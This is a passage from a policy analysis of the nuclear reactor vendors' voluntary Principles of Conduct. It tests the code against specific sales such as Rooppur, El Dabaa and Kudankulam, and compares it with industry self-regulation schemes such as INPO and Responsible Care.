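Carnegie has since taken a different approach to the subject. In February 2026, Levite, who had presented the original code to the press in 2011, and Toby Dalton, who helps run Carnegie's nuclear policy programme, published nine draft "Principles for Responsible Nuclear Conduct". Interest in nuclear power is rising again, and some governments have promised to triple or quadruple their nuclear generation by 2050. Their article, *Promoting Responsible Nuclear Energy Conduct* (2026), argues that this expansion needs a stronger political foundation, because distrust between countries makes it harder to cooperate on the risks.

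The new draft is addressed mainly to governments. States that have nuclear energy technology, or want it, would use their authority to make sure plants are built, run and dismantled in strict accordance with the relevant conventions and standards. Countries with the technology would help others use it safely. All states would work more closely with the IAEA, secure their nuclear materials and try to prevent the spread of weapons.

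Several of the nine principles cover matters that the vendors never addressed. States would treat nuclear power plants as "militarily untouchable targets" and let the IAEA monitor their safety during a war. Levite and Dalton cite the occupation of a Ukrainian plant as an example of the danger. Countries that use nuclear technology in new ways, such as on ships or in space, would accept additional obligations. States with nuclear weapons would commit to work towards disarmament.

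Only the fourth principle is addressed mainly to companies. It applies to private and state-owned enterprises in every phase of nuclear power, so it covers operators and fuel companies as well as reactor vendors. This is close to what Kondo had suggested in 2013. The enterprises would follow international agreements and good industry practice, reflect them in their decisions and contracts, and share information widely. They would also require the same of their subcontractors, whereas the vendors had mostly promised to inform and encourage theirs.

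The new draft also changes the duty to report suspicions. An enterprise that notices its technology being used in ways that depart from "responsible peaceful practices" would alert "all appropriate authorities". Those authorities could include the IAEA, which the vendors had left out of clause 5.4, and the duty could cover safety problems as well as weapons. The draft removes that clause's warning between competitors, which avoids the competition law problems it raised.

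The new draft is much less specific than the vendors' code. It has no equivalent of the conditions that a vendor checks before signing a contract, and it sets no deadline for a liability law. It keeps the rule that protected vendors most, under which operators would be liable for any damage. A company could reasonably read the fourth principle as a reason to refuse a badly prepared customer, but the draft does not say this explicitly, while the old clauses nearly did.

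Levite and Dalton also changed the drafting process. Carnegie had kept governments out of the earlier drafting, but this time it held discussions in New York with officials from a broad range of governments, with help from Romania's mission to the United Nations. Representatives of governments and multilateral banks then discussed the draft at a retreat in November 2025. The banks' involvement is promising because lenders can refuse to finance a project, which gives them a power over vendors that Carnegie never had.

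Working with governments makes the new principles harder to adopt. Ten companies could decide for themselves to adopt the vendors' code, but Levite and Dalton think the best route for the new principles is through a major international forum, such as the UN General Assembly or the G20. They admit that states could find it difficult to agree on each principle separately, and hope that a short package will be easier to accept. The package also ties nuclear safety to disarmament, on which governments have disagreed for decades, so a state could support everything in the draft about power plants and still refuse to endorse it.

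The article does not mention the 2011 code or discuss why its review process stopped. It calls for existing institutions such as the IAEA and the operators' association to become stronger and more transparent, which might eventually provide better checks than a meeting of competitors. For now, the draft includes no secretariat, reporting schedule or review meetings for companies, so a vendor that endorsed it would have less to explain than one that attended the 2013 meeting in Toronto.

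## Did the code change what vendors sold, and to whom?

Carnegie designed the Principles to influence vendors before they signed contracts, so any effect should be visible in reactor sales. The best evidence would be that a vendor refused or delayed a sale because the customer's country did not meet a clause of the code. It would also count if a vendor changed a contract term to satisfy the code, or if a government joined a treaty because a vendor asked it to.

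There is no known documented case of the code changing what a vendor sold or to whom. In their 2012 article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Perkovich and Radzinsky describe no sale that a vendor turned down or altered, though they were writing only a year after the launch. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's release on the Toronto meeting, *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting* (2013), mentions one case study on the "successful development of nuclear power programs" but doesn't name the country. Carnegie's project page gives no example either.

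This doesn't prove that nothing happened, since a vendor that turned a government away would have good reason to keep quiet in case that government became a customer later. But the secretariat could have reported a success without naming the company or the country, and it had reason to, because it was trying to recruit new adopters at the time.

Adopters did abandon some projects, but usually for financial reasons. Hitachi, for instance, withdrew from a plant at Wylfa in Wales in 2020 after failing to agree on financing. The code gave it no reason to withdraw, since Britain had a strong regulator and had long been a party to the main conventions.

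A sale can also comply with the code without being influenced by it. If a country joined the safety convention in 1996 and bought a reactor in 2015, the vendor met clause 1.1 without doing anything. To show influence, one would need evidence that a vendor or a government changed its behaviour after 2011, and some reason to connect the change with the Principles.

### Four contracts

Rosatom has won most of the adopters' foreign orders since the launch. Schepers (2019), in *Russia's Nuclear Energy Exports*, found that Westinghouse had signed no new contract since 2007. Besides the projects it was finishing in Finland and China, Framatome had one, for two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Britain. KEPCO sold four reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009, before the code existed. Rosatom said in 2018 that it was working on 36 reactors in 12 countries.

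Checking contracts against the Principles therefore mostly tests one company, Russia's state-owned Rosatom. The check is still useful because many of Rosatom's customers were countries that had never run a power reactor, and the drafters had such countries in mind.

The table covers four of its sales. The treaty dates come mainly from official IAEA lists: *Egypt, Arab Republic of*, *Bangladesh, People's Republic of* and the factsheet for Belarus. *Hungary*, from Columbia University's K=1 Project, lists the safety and physical protection conventions for that country, and the Republic of Hungary reports that it put the waste convention into national law in 2001.

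| Plant and contract date | Safety convention | Physical protection convention and 2005 amendment | Waste convention | Liability convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, 2012 | Party since 1999 | Party to the convention; joined the amendment in September 2023 | Party since 2003 | Vienna Convention since 1998, and its 1997 protocol since 2003 |
| Paks II, Hungary, December 2014 | Party | Party to both | Party | Vienna Convention |
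| Rooppur, Bangladesh, December 2015 | Party since 1996 | Party to the convention; joined the amendment in July 2017 | Joined in September 2025 | None, as of February 2026 |
| El Dabaa, Egypt, December 2017 | Signed in 1994; ratified in September 2023 | Party to neither, as of February 2026 | Not a party, as of February 2026 | Vienna Convention since 1977 |

Rosatom signs contracts through several subsidiaries, which complicates the comparison. According to the IAEA's profile of Hungary's nuclear programme, NIAEP signed the contract for Paks II, and it is not on Carnegie's list of adopters. A lawyer could argue that the Principles never applied to that sale. But NIAEP belonged to the same group as Rusatom Overseas, which is on the list, and a customer could reasonably have expected the whole group to follow one code.

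Hungary passes easily, but we can learn almost nothing from this about the code's influence. It had run reactors since the 1980s and had joined the conventions long before 2011. It also revised its safety rules in the second half of 2014, and its extended requirements for new plants took effect on the day work under the main contract began. The IAEA's profile attributes the revision to new Western European requirements, foreign construction experience and Hungary's own licensing experience, and doesn't mention the vendor.

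The Hungarian project also provides an example of an effective outside check. The European Commission suspended the main contract from November 2015 to April 2017 while it carried out investigations, including one into state aid. The Commission could do this because it had legal authority over Hungary, whereas the vendors' review meetings had no legal authority over anyone.

Belarus had also joined most of the conventions before the launch. The exception was the amendment on physical protection, which it ratified almost three years after its first new reactor began supplying electricity. That is hard to reconcile with a clause under which the customer state should join in a "timely fashion".

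Bangladesh is a more mixed case. It joined the same amendment about eighteen months after it signed the contract and before the first concrete was poured, so a vendor could call that timely. It took almost ten years to join the waste convention, although the code also accepts a country that applies the convention's principles without joining. The first fuel reached Rooppur in 2023, but Bangladesh still had not joined a liability convention in February 2026. The sale therefore satisfied Principle 4 only if Bangladesh's own law gave equivalent protection by the time the fuel arrived.

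Schepers reports that Russia agreed to take back the spent fuel from Bangladesh, a term of the deal that does fit the code's aims. Russia reprocesses such fuel and returns the radioactive waste, so Bangladesh needs fewer facilities but still needs somewhere to put the waste. The code probably wasn't the reason for this term. Russia had changed its law in 2001 to allow such arrangements, and Rosatom uses them to attract new customers. In Turkey, it was the buyer that insisted on take-back.

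El Dabaa is much harder to defend. Egypt's old signature on the safety convention could count as a stated intention to join, and Egypt ratified that convention before the plant's planned start. But more than eight years after the contract, it had joined neither the physical protection convention nor its amendment. Rosatom may have judged in good faith that Egypt would join soon and been badly wrong. It may also never have asked whether Egypt would join, or may have stopped applying the Principles after Carnegie suspended the Principles project in 2016.

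Whether Egypt met the code's condition on liability depends on how one reads the code. The exporters accept a treaty relationship under the Vienna Convention "as amended". Egypt and Russia both belong to the original 1963 convention, but neither has joined the 1997 protocol, which raised the minimum compensation to 300 million special drawing rights. If "as amended" requires the protocol, Egypt would also have needed a suitable national law.

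The suspension can't explain Rosatom's sale to Iran. In November 2014, three weeks after the review meeting in Seoul, the company agreed to build two more reactors at Bushehr. Under the code, Rosatom was supposed to believe that Iran would join the security conventions promptly and in good faith. More than four years later, according to Schepers, Iran had ratified none of the main conventions on safety, physical protection, nuclear terrorism and waste.

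### Why did customers join the treaties?

Egypt's ratification of the safety convention is the only change in the table that clearly matches one of the code's deadlines. Egyptian officials explained the decision in terms of safety. *A parliamentary committee approves Egypt joining IAEA's Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Essam El-Din, 2023) quotes the committee's chairman, Hossam Awadallah, on the convention's aim of committing members to a high level of safety. Ahram Online's *Egypt ratifies Nuclear Safety Convention* reports that Egypt's ambassador to the IAEA said joining reflected a growing commitment to nuclear safety.

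The date of Egypt's ratification suggests that the IAEA had more to do with it than the vendor did. Egypt ratified on 25 September 2023, the same day that Belarus ratified the physical protection amendment, and the agency was holding its annual General Conference that week. Governments often use the conference to complete such formalities. Rosatom may have encouraged both countries privately, but the conference alone could explain the shared date.

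Russia's agreements with its customers support the same conclusion. Schepers found that they require compliance with export controls and safeguards but, except in India's case, don't require the customer to join any treaty beyond the nonproliferation treaty. Russia encourages its customers to join the safety and security conventions but doesn't require it. Few other supplier governments do either, and Schepers reports that suppliers resisted calls to make the safety convention mandatory.

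Rosatom could have put stricter conditions in its commercial contracts, which are separate from these agreements and mostly secret. It had the bargaining power, since Russia was lending Bangladesh $11.85 billion of Rooppur's $12.65 billion cost, and Egypt $25 billion for El Dabaa. But a government that uses cheap loans to win customers has little reason to make the loans harder to accept. In 2017, Levite and Dalton called Russia's reactor exports "a loss leader" for wider political ties, and saw pressure to relax standards because the projects were so expensive.

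Levite and Dalton also urged leading nuclear states to expect every country that has or plans reactors to implement a list of conventions on safety, physical protection, waste, liability and emergencies. The list closely resembles the conditions that the vendors had accepted in 2011, when Levite helped present the code. Their proposal would have been much less necessary if vendors had been applying those conditions consistently.

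### India's liability law

The closest vendors came to refusing a sale on grounds the code covers was in India. Its parliament passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act in August 2010, when public anger over the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal was still strong. Two of the act's provisions suited the vendors. It made the operator liable to victims regardless of fault, and it capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees.

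They objected that suppliers could still be liable after the operator had paid compensation. The act let the operator recover its money from a supplier if their contract provided for it or if somebody had caused the accident intentionally. Both grounds are standard, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation allows them. But the act also allowed recovery when the supplier had provided defective equipment or substandard services. Another section preserved claims under other Indian laws, and vendors feared that victims could use it to sue them directly.

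The American vendors held back. GE's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, said in 2015 that the company would not take on the risk. Westinghouse negotiated over six reactors but never signed a construction contract, although its bankruptcy in 2017 was a further obstacle. AREVA, and later EDF, also spent years discussing six reactors at Jaitapur without reaching a final agreement, though price and financing were difficult there too.

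Rosatom agreed in 2014 to build a third and fourth reactor at Kudankulam, in southern India, even though India had not yet ratified the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. Both reactors were under construction when Schepers wrote.

Principle 4 probably permitted both decisions, since it covers only victims' claims. GE could conclude that the Indian law fell short while Rosatom, at about the same time, concluded that it was adequate. A condition that allows opposite conclusions about the same law does little to stop one adopter from taking business that another has refused.

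There is also little reason to credit the code with GE's decision. American suppliers had been complaining about foreign liability for at least a decade before the code's launch, and GE had reason to refuse even without a code, because refusing protected it from lawsuits.

India's ratification of the convention in February 2016 is the best candidate for a case where a government joined a treaty because vendors wanted it to, but India's commitment to join predates the Principles. India told the United States in 2008 that it would join, and it signed in 2010. The American government was also pressing it to join.

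India's replacement act of December 2025 largely settled the vendors' main complaint by dropping the operator's right to recover damages from suppliers for defective equipment. The change came nine years after Carnegie suspended the project, when India was seeking private and foreign investment in a large nuclear expansion.

### Forged certificates and irregular records

The vendors also made promises about their own products and conduct. Two scandals tested these promises while the code was supposedly in use.

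In November 2012, South Korean authorities disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. The following May, they found that test results for safety-related control cables were also false, and shut down more reactors. Private certification bodies had multiplied and were competing for the suppliers' business, so the suppliers had power over their inspectors. KEPCO had adopted the Principles, and its subsidiaries included both the plants' operator and KEPCO E&C, which was responsible for design and for checking test reports.

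The scandal concerned plants in Korea, so it did not directly breach a code about exports. But KEPCO was selling the same kind of reactor to the United Arab Emirates and relied on much of the same industry to build it.

The vendors met in Toronto four months after the cable scandal broke. Carnegie's release welcomes "the steady progress made by all vendors" but doesn't mention the forgeries, and its list of vendors attending doesn't include KEPCO.

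A year later the vendors met in Seoul. The day before the date on their revised text, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear fraud figures back on job* (2014) reported that three senior officials who had resigned over the counterfeit parts had found new jobs, one within two months and the others within nine. An opposition lawmaker, Chun Soon-ok, had raised the matter at a parliamentary audit of KEPCO E&C. It was relevant to the code's ethics clauses, but there is no public sign that the vendors discussed it.

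The vendors may have responded to the Korean scandal by revising the code. Between January 2013 and October 2014 they added a stricter clause on suppliers' quality assurance, which fits the scandal in both timing and subject. But neither Carnegie nor the vendors gave a reason for the change, and a company could have wanted tighter control of its suppliers anyway. If the forgeries did prompt the change, it is the best example of the vendors using the review process to learn from a failure.

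In France, AREVA disclosed in spring 2016 that it had found irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files at its Le Creusot forge, which makes large steel parts for reactors. Some records had omissions or altered results. The files went back to 1965, and AREVA bought the forge only in 2006, so many of the irregularities were much older than the code. But AREVA had owned the forge the whole time since adopting the code without discovering the problem.

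France's nuclear regulator started the inquiry that found the problem at AREVA's Le Creusot forge. After tests showed too much carbon in parts of the new reactor vessel at Flamanville, the regulator pressed AREVA to examine the forge's past work. Regulators in other countries then checked components from Le Creusot that their countries had received. By then the vendors' review meetings had apparently stopped, so the code's adopters had no working forum for questioning AREVA.

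Peer review would probably have missed both frauds even if the meetings had continued. A company can describe its quality procedures accurately to its competitors while someone in a workshop falsifies the results. Detecting the falsification requires access to the original records and the authority to demand more.

### China's sales to Pakistan

China National Nuclear Corporation helped draft the code but never adopted it. In 2013 it sold Pakistan two reactors for a site near Karachi, which it completed in 2021 and 2022, and at the end of 2024 it began building another at Chashma. Pakistan lacks the full-scope safeguards that the supplier guidelines require, so a company that had adopted the code would have had great difficulty making these sales.

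Government policy mainly explains the contrast, though. Most other supplier states would have refused an export licence for Pakistan, so their companies had no opportunity to show restraint, and China was not taking orders that adopters had turned down because of the Principles.

The comparison is more informative on safety and security. Pakistan joined the safety convention in 1997 and the physical protection amendment in 2016. Its record here is similar to Bangladesh's and better than Egypt's, even though Bangladesh and Egypt bought from an adopter. There are too few countries to draw a firm conclusion, but you can't tell from these customers' treaty records whether their vendors had adopted the code.

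Russia had also made its own exception for India, which is outside the nonproliferation treaty. According to Schepers, Russia justified its early reactor exports there by arguing that the deal predated the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards, an argument the United States strongly disputed. China later used a similar argument for Pakistan. In both cases, the government made the decision and its companies followed it.

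In 2017 Levite and Dalton raised broader doubts about China. They questioned its commitment to making high standards a condition of supply, and thought it would probably take substantial risks in countries new to nuclear power to compete with Russia. A vendor that expects such competition will be more reluctant to turn a customer away, whatever it has promised.

### The defenders' case

The code's supporters described more modest benefits than cancelled sales. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Levite said at the launch that drafting the code had educated the companies and made them more aware of their social responsibilities. He also described the Principles as a roadmap for vendors and customers entering the market. Adopters in Toronto praised the quality of one another's presentations and the benefits of building on other companies' ideas.

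The checklists at Mitsubishi and Hitachi-GE suggest that some of this learning was real. An employee who has to check whether a country has a waste plan may raise the question earlier, and the customer may then fix the problem before anyone considers cancelling the sale. This effect would be valuable, but outsiders would rarely see it. However, Mitsubishi's representative said the underlying practices were not new, so the checklists may have changed the paperwork more than the decisions.

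Perkovich and Radzinsky also expected the code to help buyers, who could use it to judge a vendor's conduct. A new regulator might, for example, ask why a company was offering less rigorous safety documents than it would prepare at home. This is a sensible use of a public text and takes almost no effort. But no buyer is known to have rejected or renegotiated an offer using the code, and a country that depends on the vendor's government for most of the money is in a weak position to try.

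The code's endorsements were impressive, but they are weak evidence of results. Supporters included the heads of nuclear safety bodies in France and South Korea, the operators' association and prominent people in finance. Most of them had endorsed the code by 2012, before the vendors had much experience of applying it. In Toronto, three current or former regulators praised the code's role in reinforcing high standards, but two of them, Richard Meserve and André-Claude Lacoste, were also advisers to the project. The third, Michael Binder, the head of Canada's regulator, was not an adviser.

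The code had some use in policy advice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences drew on Principle 4 in its work on liability rules for Southeast Asia, where several governments had considered buying their first reactors. It presented the vendors' list of features as a guide to what suppliers would look for. A government drafting a liability law could use the list to avoid India's difficulties, even if no vendor ever raised the Principles in negotiations. The advice was most useful on liability, where vendors had the strongest commercial reason to insist on their terms.

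## How does the code compare with self-regulation that had means of enforcement?

The reactor vendors had no way to penalise a company that ignored the Principles. They relied on each company's concern for its own reputation and the industry's. Researchers who study industry self-regulation disagree about whether that can be enough.

### Why competitors might police one another

Gunningham and Rees (1997) are among the optimists, arguing that self-regulation can work well in at least some settings. In their view, economists overlooked it because they study individuals rather than groups, and regulation scholars dismissed it too early. They argue that an industry can develop its own morality and that companies can build responsibility into their routines. But they also discuss outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties, so they are not defending self-regulation without outside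 involvement.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes three ways a code could change behaviour without formal penalties. Companies can shame a poor performer, even in a closed meeting of chief executives. Their staff can come to share new values. Companies can also copy one another's better methods, which needs no pressure if the methods save money.

Free riding works against all of this. Suppose ten equal companies share a reputation, and a careful check on a doubtful customer costs $1 million and protects $3 million of future business, spread evenly across the industry. If all ten make these checks, each pays $1 million and gains $3 million. But a company gets back only $300,000 from its own check, so it does better by skipping it and relying on the other nine. A company with half the market would get back $1.5 million and would make the check even if nobody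 else did. Self-regulation is therefore easier in an industry with a few large firms.

A code can also attract careless companies. King and Lenox point out that such a company may join to hide among careful ones, and that after an accident it can say it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders can't see how each member behaves. An industry association can also protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them without changing what they do. Barnett and King found signs that a self-regulatory body reduced the damage that its members' troubles did to the wider industry, which benefits companies whether or not the public is any safer.

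Visible conduct and outside monitoring therefore help by making it harder for companies to pretend to comply, and sanctions deter them from trying. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* calls the classic solution "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on", because most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody can compel the minority that won't. A regulator in the background can compel them when competitors are unwilling or legally unable to punish one another.

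### A code without sanctions

The US chemical industry provides the best test of a code like the vendors'. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies in general, and required every member to take part. The programme had more than 100 management practices but no targets for plants' pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for breaking the code.

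King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and type. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their part of the industry. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, but they found no evidence that it had helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which shows how easily a general trend could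 be credited to a code.

A fair objection to this study is that companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, predicted a company's membership from conditions at its other plants. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push a company into the programme, but it would not directly reduce pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana.

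A study followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce toxic air pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' pollution relative to workforce size was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable non-members. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6 per cent a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly a year.

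Both studies measured routine emissions, and Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. But the programme resembled the Principles in the most important respects. It relied on self-assessment and peer pressure and had no independent check. The association did not require outside certification until 2002.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities set up a much stronger system of self-regulation than the code. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. By the end of 1980, every US utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996).

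The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and described its methods in January 2011. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. They prepare for two weeks, spend two weeks at the plant, and take a week or two to write and review their findings. They watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator, and look at maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

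INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president meets the chief executives (26 of them in 2011) in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain it at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants with a 1. The commission quotes one chief executive as saying that the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

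Utilities also pay lower insurance premiums for sites with better grades. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company they own, and it covers damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight. No utility had tried this by 2011, but the commission thought that if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests a specialised insurer of this kind for frontier AI developers.

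Besides the insurer, INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania shows how the two work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate and followed up with more inspections and sharper letters. The NRC then ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

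INPO therefore took nine years to establish its authority, and needed a federal order to do so. King and Lenox report that by the time they wrote, INPO had shown its assessments to the regulator only twice. Apparently, the threat of showing them was usually enough.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

The industry's own figures show large improvements. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the oil spill commission that a typical American reactor had produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output in the 1980s and now produced about 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010).

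David and his colleagues at Stanford made a more careful comparison, using 5,349 periods of continuous operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. They estimated the risk that an unplanned outage would end each period. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment and can turn one failure into several. The average period of operation lasted 26 days before 1980 and 53 days from 1986. After allowing for maintenance schedules and differences between plants, they found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985. The fall was concentrated in plants that started with high risks, and most of the others did not improve significantly.

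One would expect this pattern if INPO's private meetings put pressure on the worst performers. But the regulator was also concentrating on them, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. Some of the worst plants had probably been unlucky before 1980 and would have improved anyway. David and colleagues did not try to separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's, and comparing the same plants before and after the accident can't do so.

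Economic changes explain some of the later improvement. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent power companies, whose prices the state did not regulate. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. Both groups belonged to INPO throughout, so membership can't account for the difference.

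INPO probably made plants safer, since it inspected them thoroughly and could make their owners act on what it found. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement would have happened with the regulator alone. Still, the evidence for INPO is much better than the evidence for the Principles, for which there are no comparable measurements.

### Secrecy and newcomers

Chief executives, site managers and the insurer see INPO's grades, but people living near a plant do not know whether it has a 1 or a 4. When INPO shares a lesson with other plants, it removes the site's name. Plant staff are more likely to admit mistakes to a visiting engineer if the admission won't appear in a newspaper, but this secrecy means the public has to trust an organisation whose board consists of executives whose plants it inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has said that INPO and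 the regulator did not examine some plants sceptically enough. It has also asked whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

INPO keeps a plant's grade from the public but gives it to people who can punish the owner. The reactor vendors also kept their results confidential, but this did more harm because nobody with power over the vendors received a report on any of them.

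New companies are now putting INPO's system under strain. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of the nine companies chosen for a US Department of Energy pilot programme to start new reactors quickly had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape. Yet they benefit from the public confidence in nuclear power that INPO's members have built up, and would suffer if the public lost that confidence.

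The regulator is also planning fewer inspections, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's inspections may be more intrusive, but INPO owes much of its influence to the regulator's power to act on them. If the government steps back because self-regulation is working, self-regulation could become less effective.

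Eleven reactor vendors now belong to INPO's supplier programme, including Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi and BWX Technologies, the successor to Babcock & Wilcox's nuclear business. All three or their predecessors had adopted the Principles, and they have since joined a body with much more experience of checking its members. But INPO mainly works on the operation of plants in the United States, and it does not decide whether a foreign government is ready to buy a reactor.

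### Operators, banks and clothing companies

Operators founded INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), after the Chernobyl accident to share good practice and lessons, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). WANO also sends teams from other operators to inspect plants and keeps their reports confidential. But it works across dozens of countries, so it has no single regulator or insurer behind it. An operator that ignores its advice mainly faces its peers' disapproval, unless its own government intervenes.

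Perkovich and Radzinsky write in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that the vendors took the idea of a secretariat partly from the Equator Principles and the Fair Labor Association. The vendors borrowed less from these schemes' means of enforcement.

Banks that adopt the Equator Principles assess the social and environmental risks of the large projects they finance, such as dams and pipelines. They write the necessary safeguards into the loan agreement, and independent consultants review the riskiest projects. A bank usually pays out a loan in stages, so it can stop paying if the borrower breaks the terms. The reactor vendors made their judgments before signing a contract and did not promise to stop work if a government later broke its commitments. The Equator Principles are a weaker check on the banks themselves, which largely apply them on their own.

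The Fair Labor Association, founded in 1998, has stronger means of enforcement. Clothing companies accept a code on working conditions, and independent monitors visit factories that supply them. Perkovich and Radzinsky describe it as one of the oldest and largest schemes of its kind. The association publishes results, hears complaints from outsiders, and can withdraw a company's accreditation. Its monitors can't visit every factory, but a company has to consider that its suppliers may be inspected.

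| Scheme | Monitoring | Publication | Sanctions | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Expert teams inspect every US site about every two years | Grades are secret; members receive anonymous lessons | Pressure from other chief executives; higher premiums; possible loss of insurance | A federal regulator can close a plant |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Teams from other operators inspect plants | Reports are confidential | Peer pressure | No common regulator |
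| Equator Principles | Banks assess projects; consultants review the riskiest | Banks report on how they apply the principles | Lenders can enforce loan terms; a bank can lose its membership | World Bank Group standards, but no regulator enforces the scheme |
| Fair Labor Association | Independent monitors visit factories | The association publishes results | Loss of accreditation | Early support from the US government, but no legal power |
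| Responsible Care, before 2002 | Companies assess themselves | Self-assessments go to the association | Expulsion, in theory | None for the code; the government publishes plants' emissions |
| Reactor vendors' Principles | Companies assess themselves and discuss the results | Anonymous summaries | None | Endorsements from officials |

### What the vendors had and lacked

The vendors began with some advantages. Only twelve companies adopted the code, several of them related, and they included nearly every exporter outside China, so careless companies had little opportunity to avoid the code by staying out. All of the vendors stood to lose if an accident turned the public against nuclear power, and Carnegie gave them a chairman who did not lobby for the industry. The oil spill commission thought it essential to keep policing separate from lobbying. It judged that the American Petroleum Institute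 could not credibly police drilling because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

The vendors' code lacked almost all the other features that made enforcement possible elsewhere. A power plant stays in one place for decades, and an inspector can measure its shutdowns and radiation doses. A vendor's judgment about a foreign government is harder to check, because it is a private opinion in a confidential file and years may pass before anyone can tell whether it was reasonable. The vendors appointed nobody to read those files, and their review meetings ended after about three years.

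The vendors also competed much more directly than the utilities that founded INPO. King and Lenox, citing Joseph Rees's study of INPO, note that government regulation had reduced economic competition among the utilities. A utility executive who admitted to a bad grade was therefore unlikely to lose customers to the other utilities, while a vendor that admitted to misjudging a country could easily lose the next contract to another vendor at the same meeting.

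An insurer could not easily have supplied the missing enforcement. Where the law channels claims to the operator, as Principle 4 asks, the vendor has little accident liability to insure, so no insurer has much reason to examine how the vendor chooses its customers. Channeling was the protection the vendors most wanted, but it removed one of the outside checks that made INPO effective.

The code's most serious omission was outside monitoring, because nobody can fairly punish or reward a company without knowing what it did. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The vendors met regulators and other knowledgeable outsiders at their reviews, but did not give them the information needed to judge a particular sale.

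### Could the vendors have agreed to more?

One objection to a stronger code is that these companies would never have signed it. Rosatom is a state company, others depended on their governments for loans and diplomatic support, and no regulator had authority over all of them. China National Nuclear Corporation declined to sign even the weaker code that was adopted. A strict code among American, Japanese and French vendors would have been easier to enforce, but Rosatom went on to win most of the adopters' foreign orders, so the code would not have covered most of those sales. It might also have sent more customers to Russia.

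This is a good explanation for the lack of penalties. Competition law was another obstacle. The oil spill commission thought even oil companies, working under a single government, would need assurances about antitrust law before joining a body like INPO.

The reply is less convincing about monitoring. WANO's members include state-owned operators from Russia and China, and they let foreign engineers inspect their plants on condition that the reports stay confidential. Vendors' sales files are more commercially sensitive than a plant's maintenance records, but an outside auditor could have read them in confidence, without vendors jointly penalizing anyone or publicly criticizing a government. There is no public record of a vendor refusing such a proposal.

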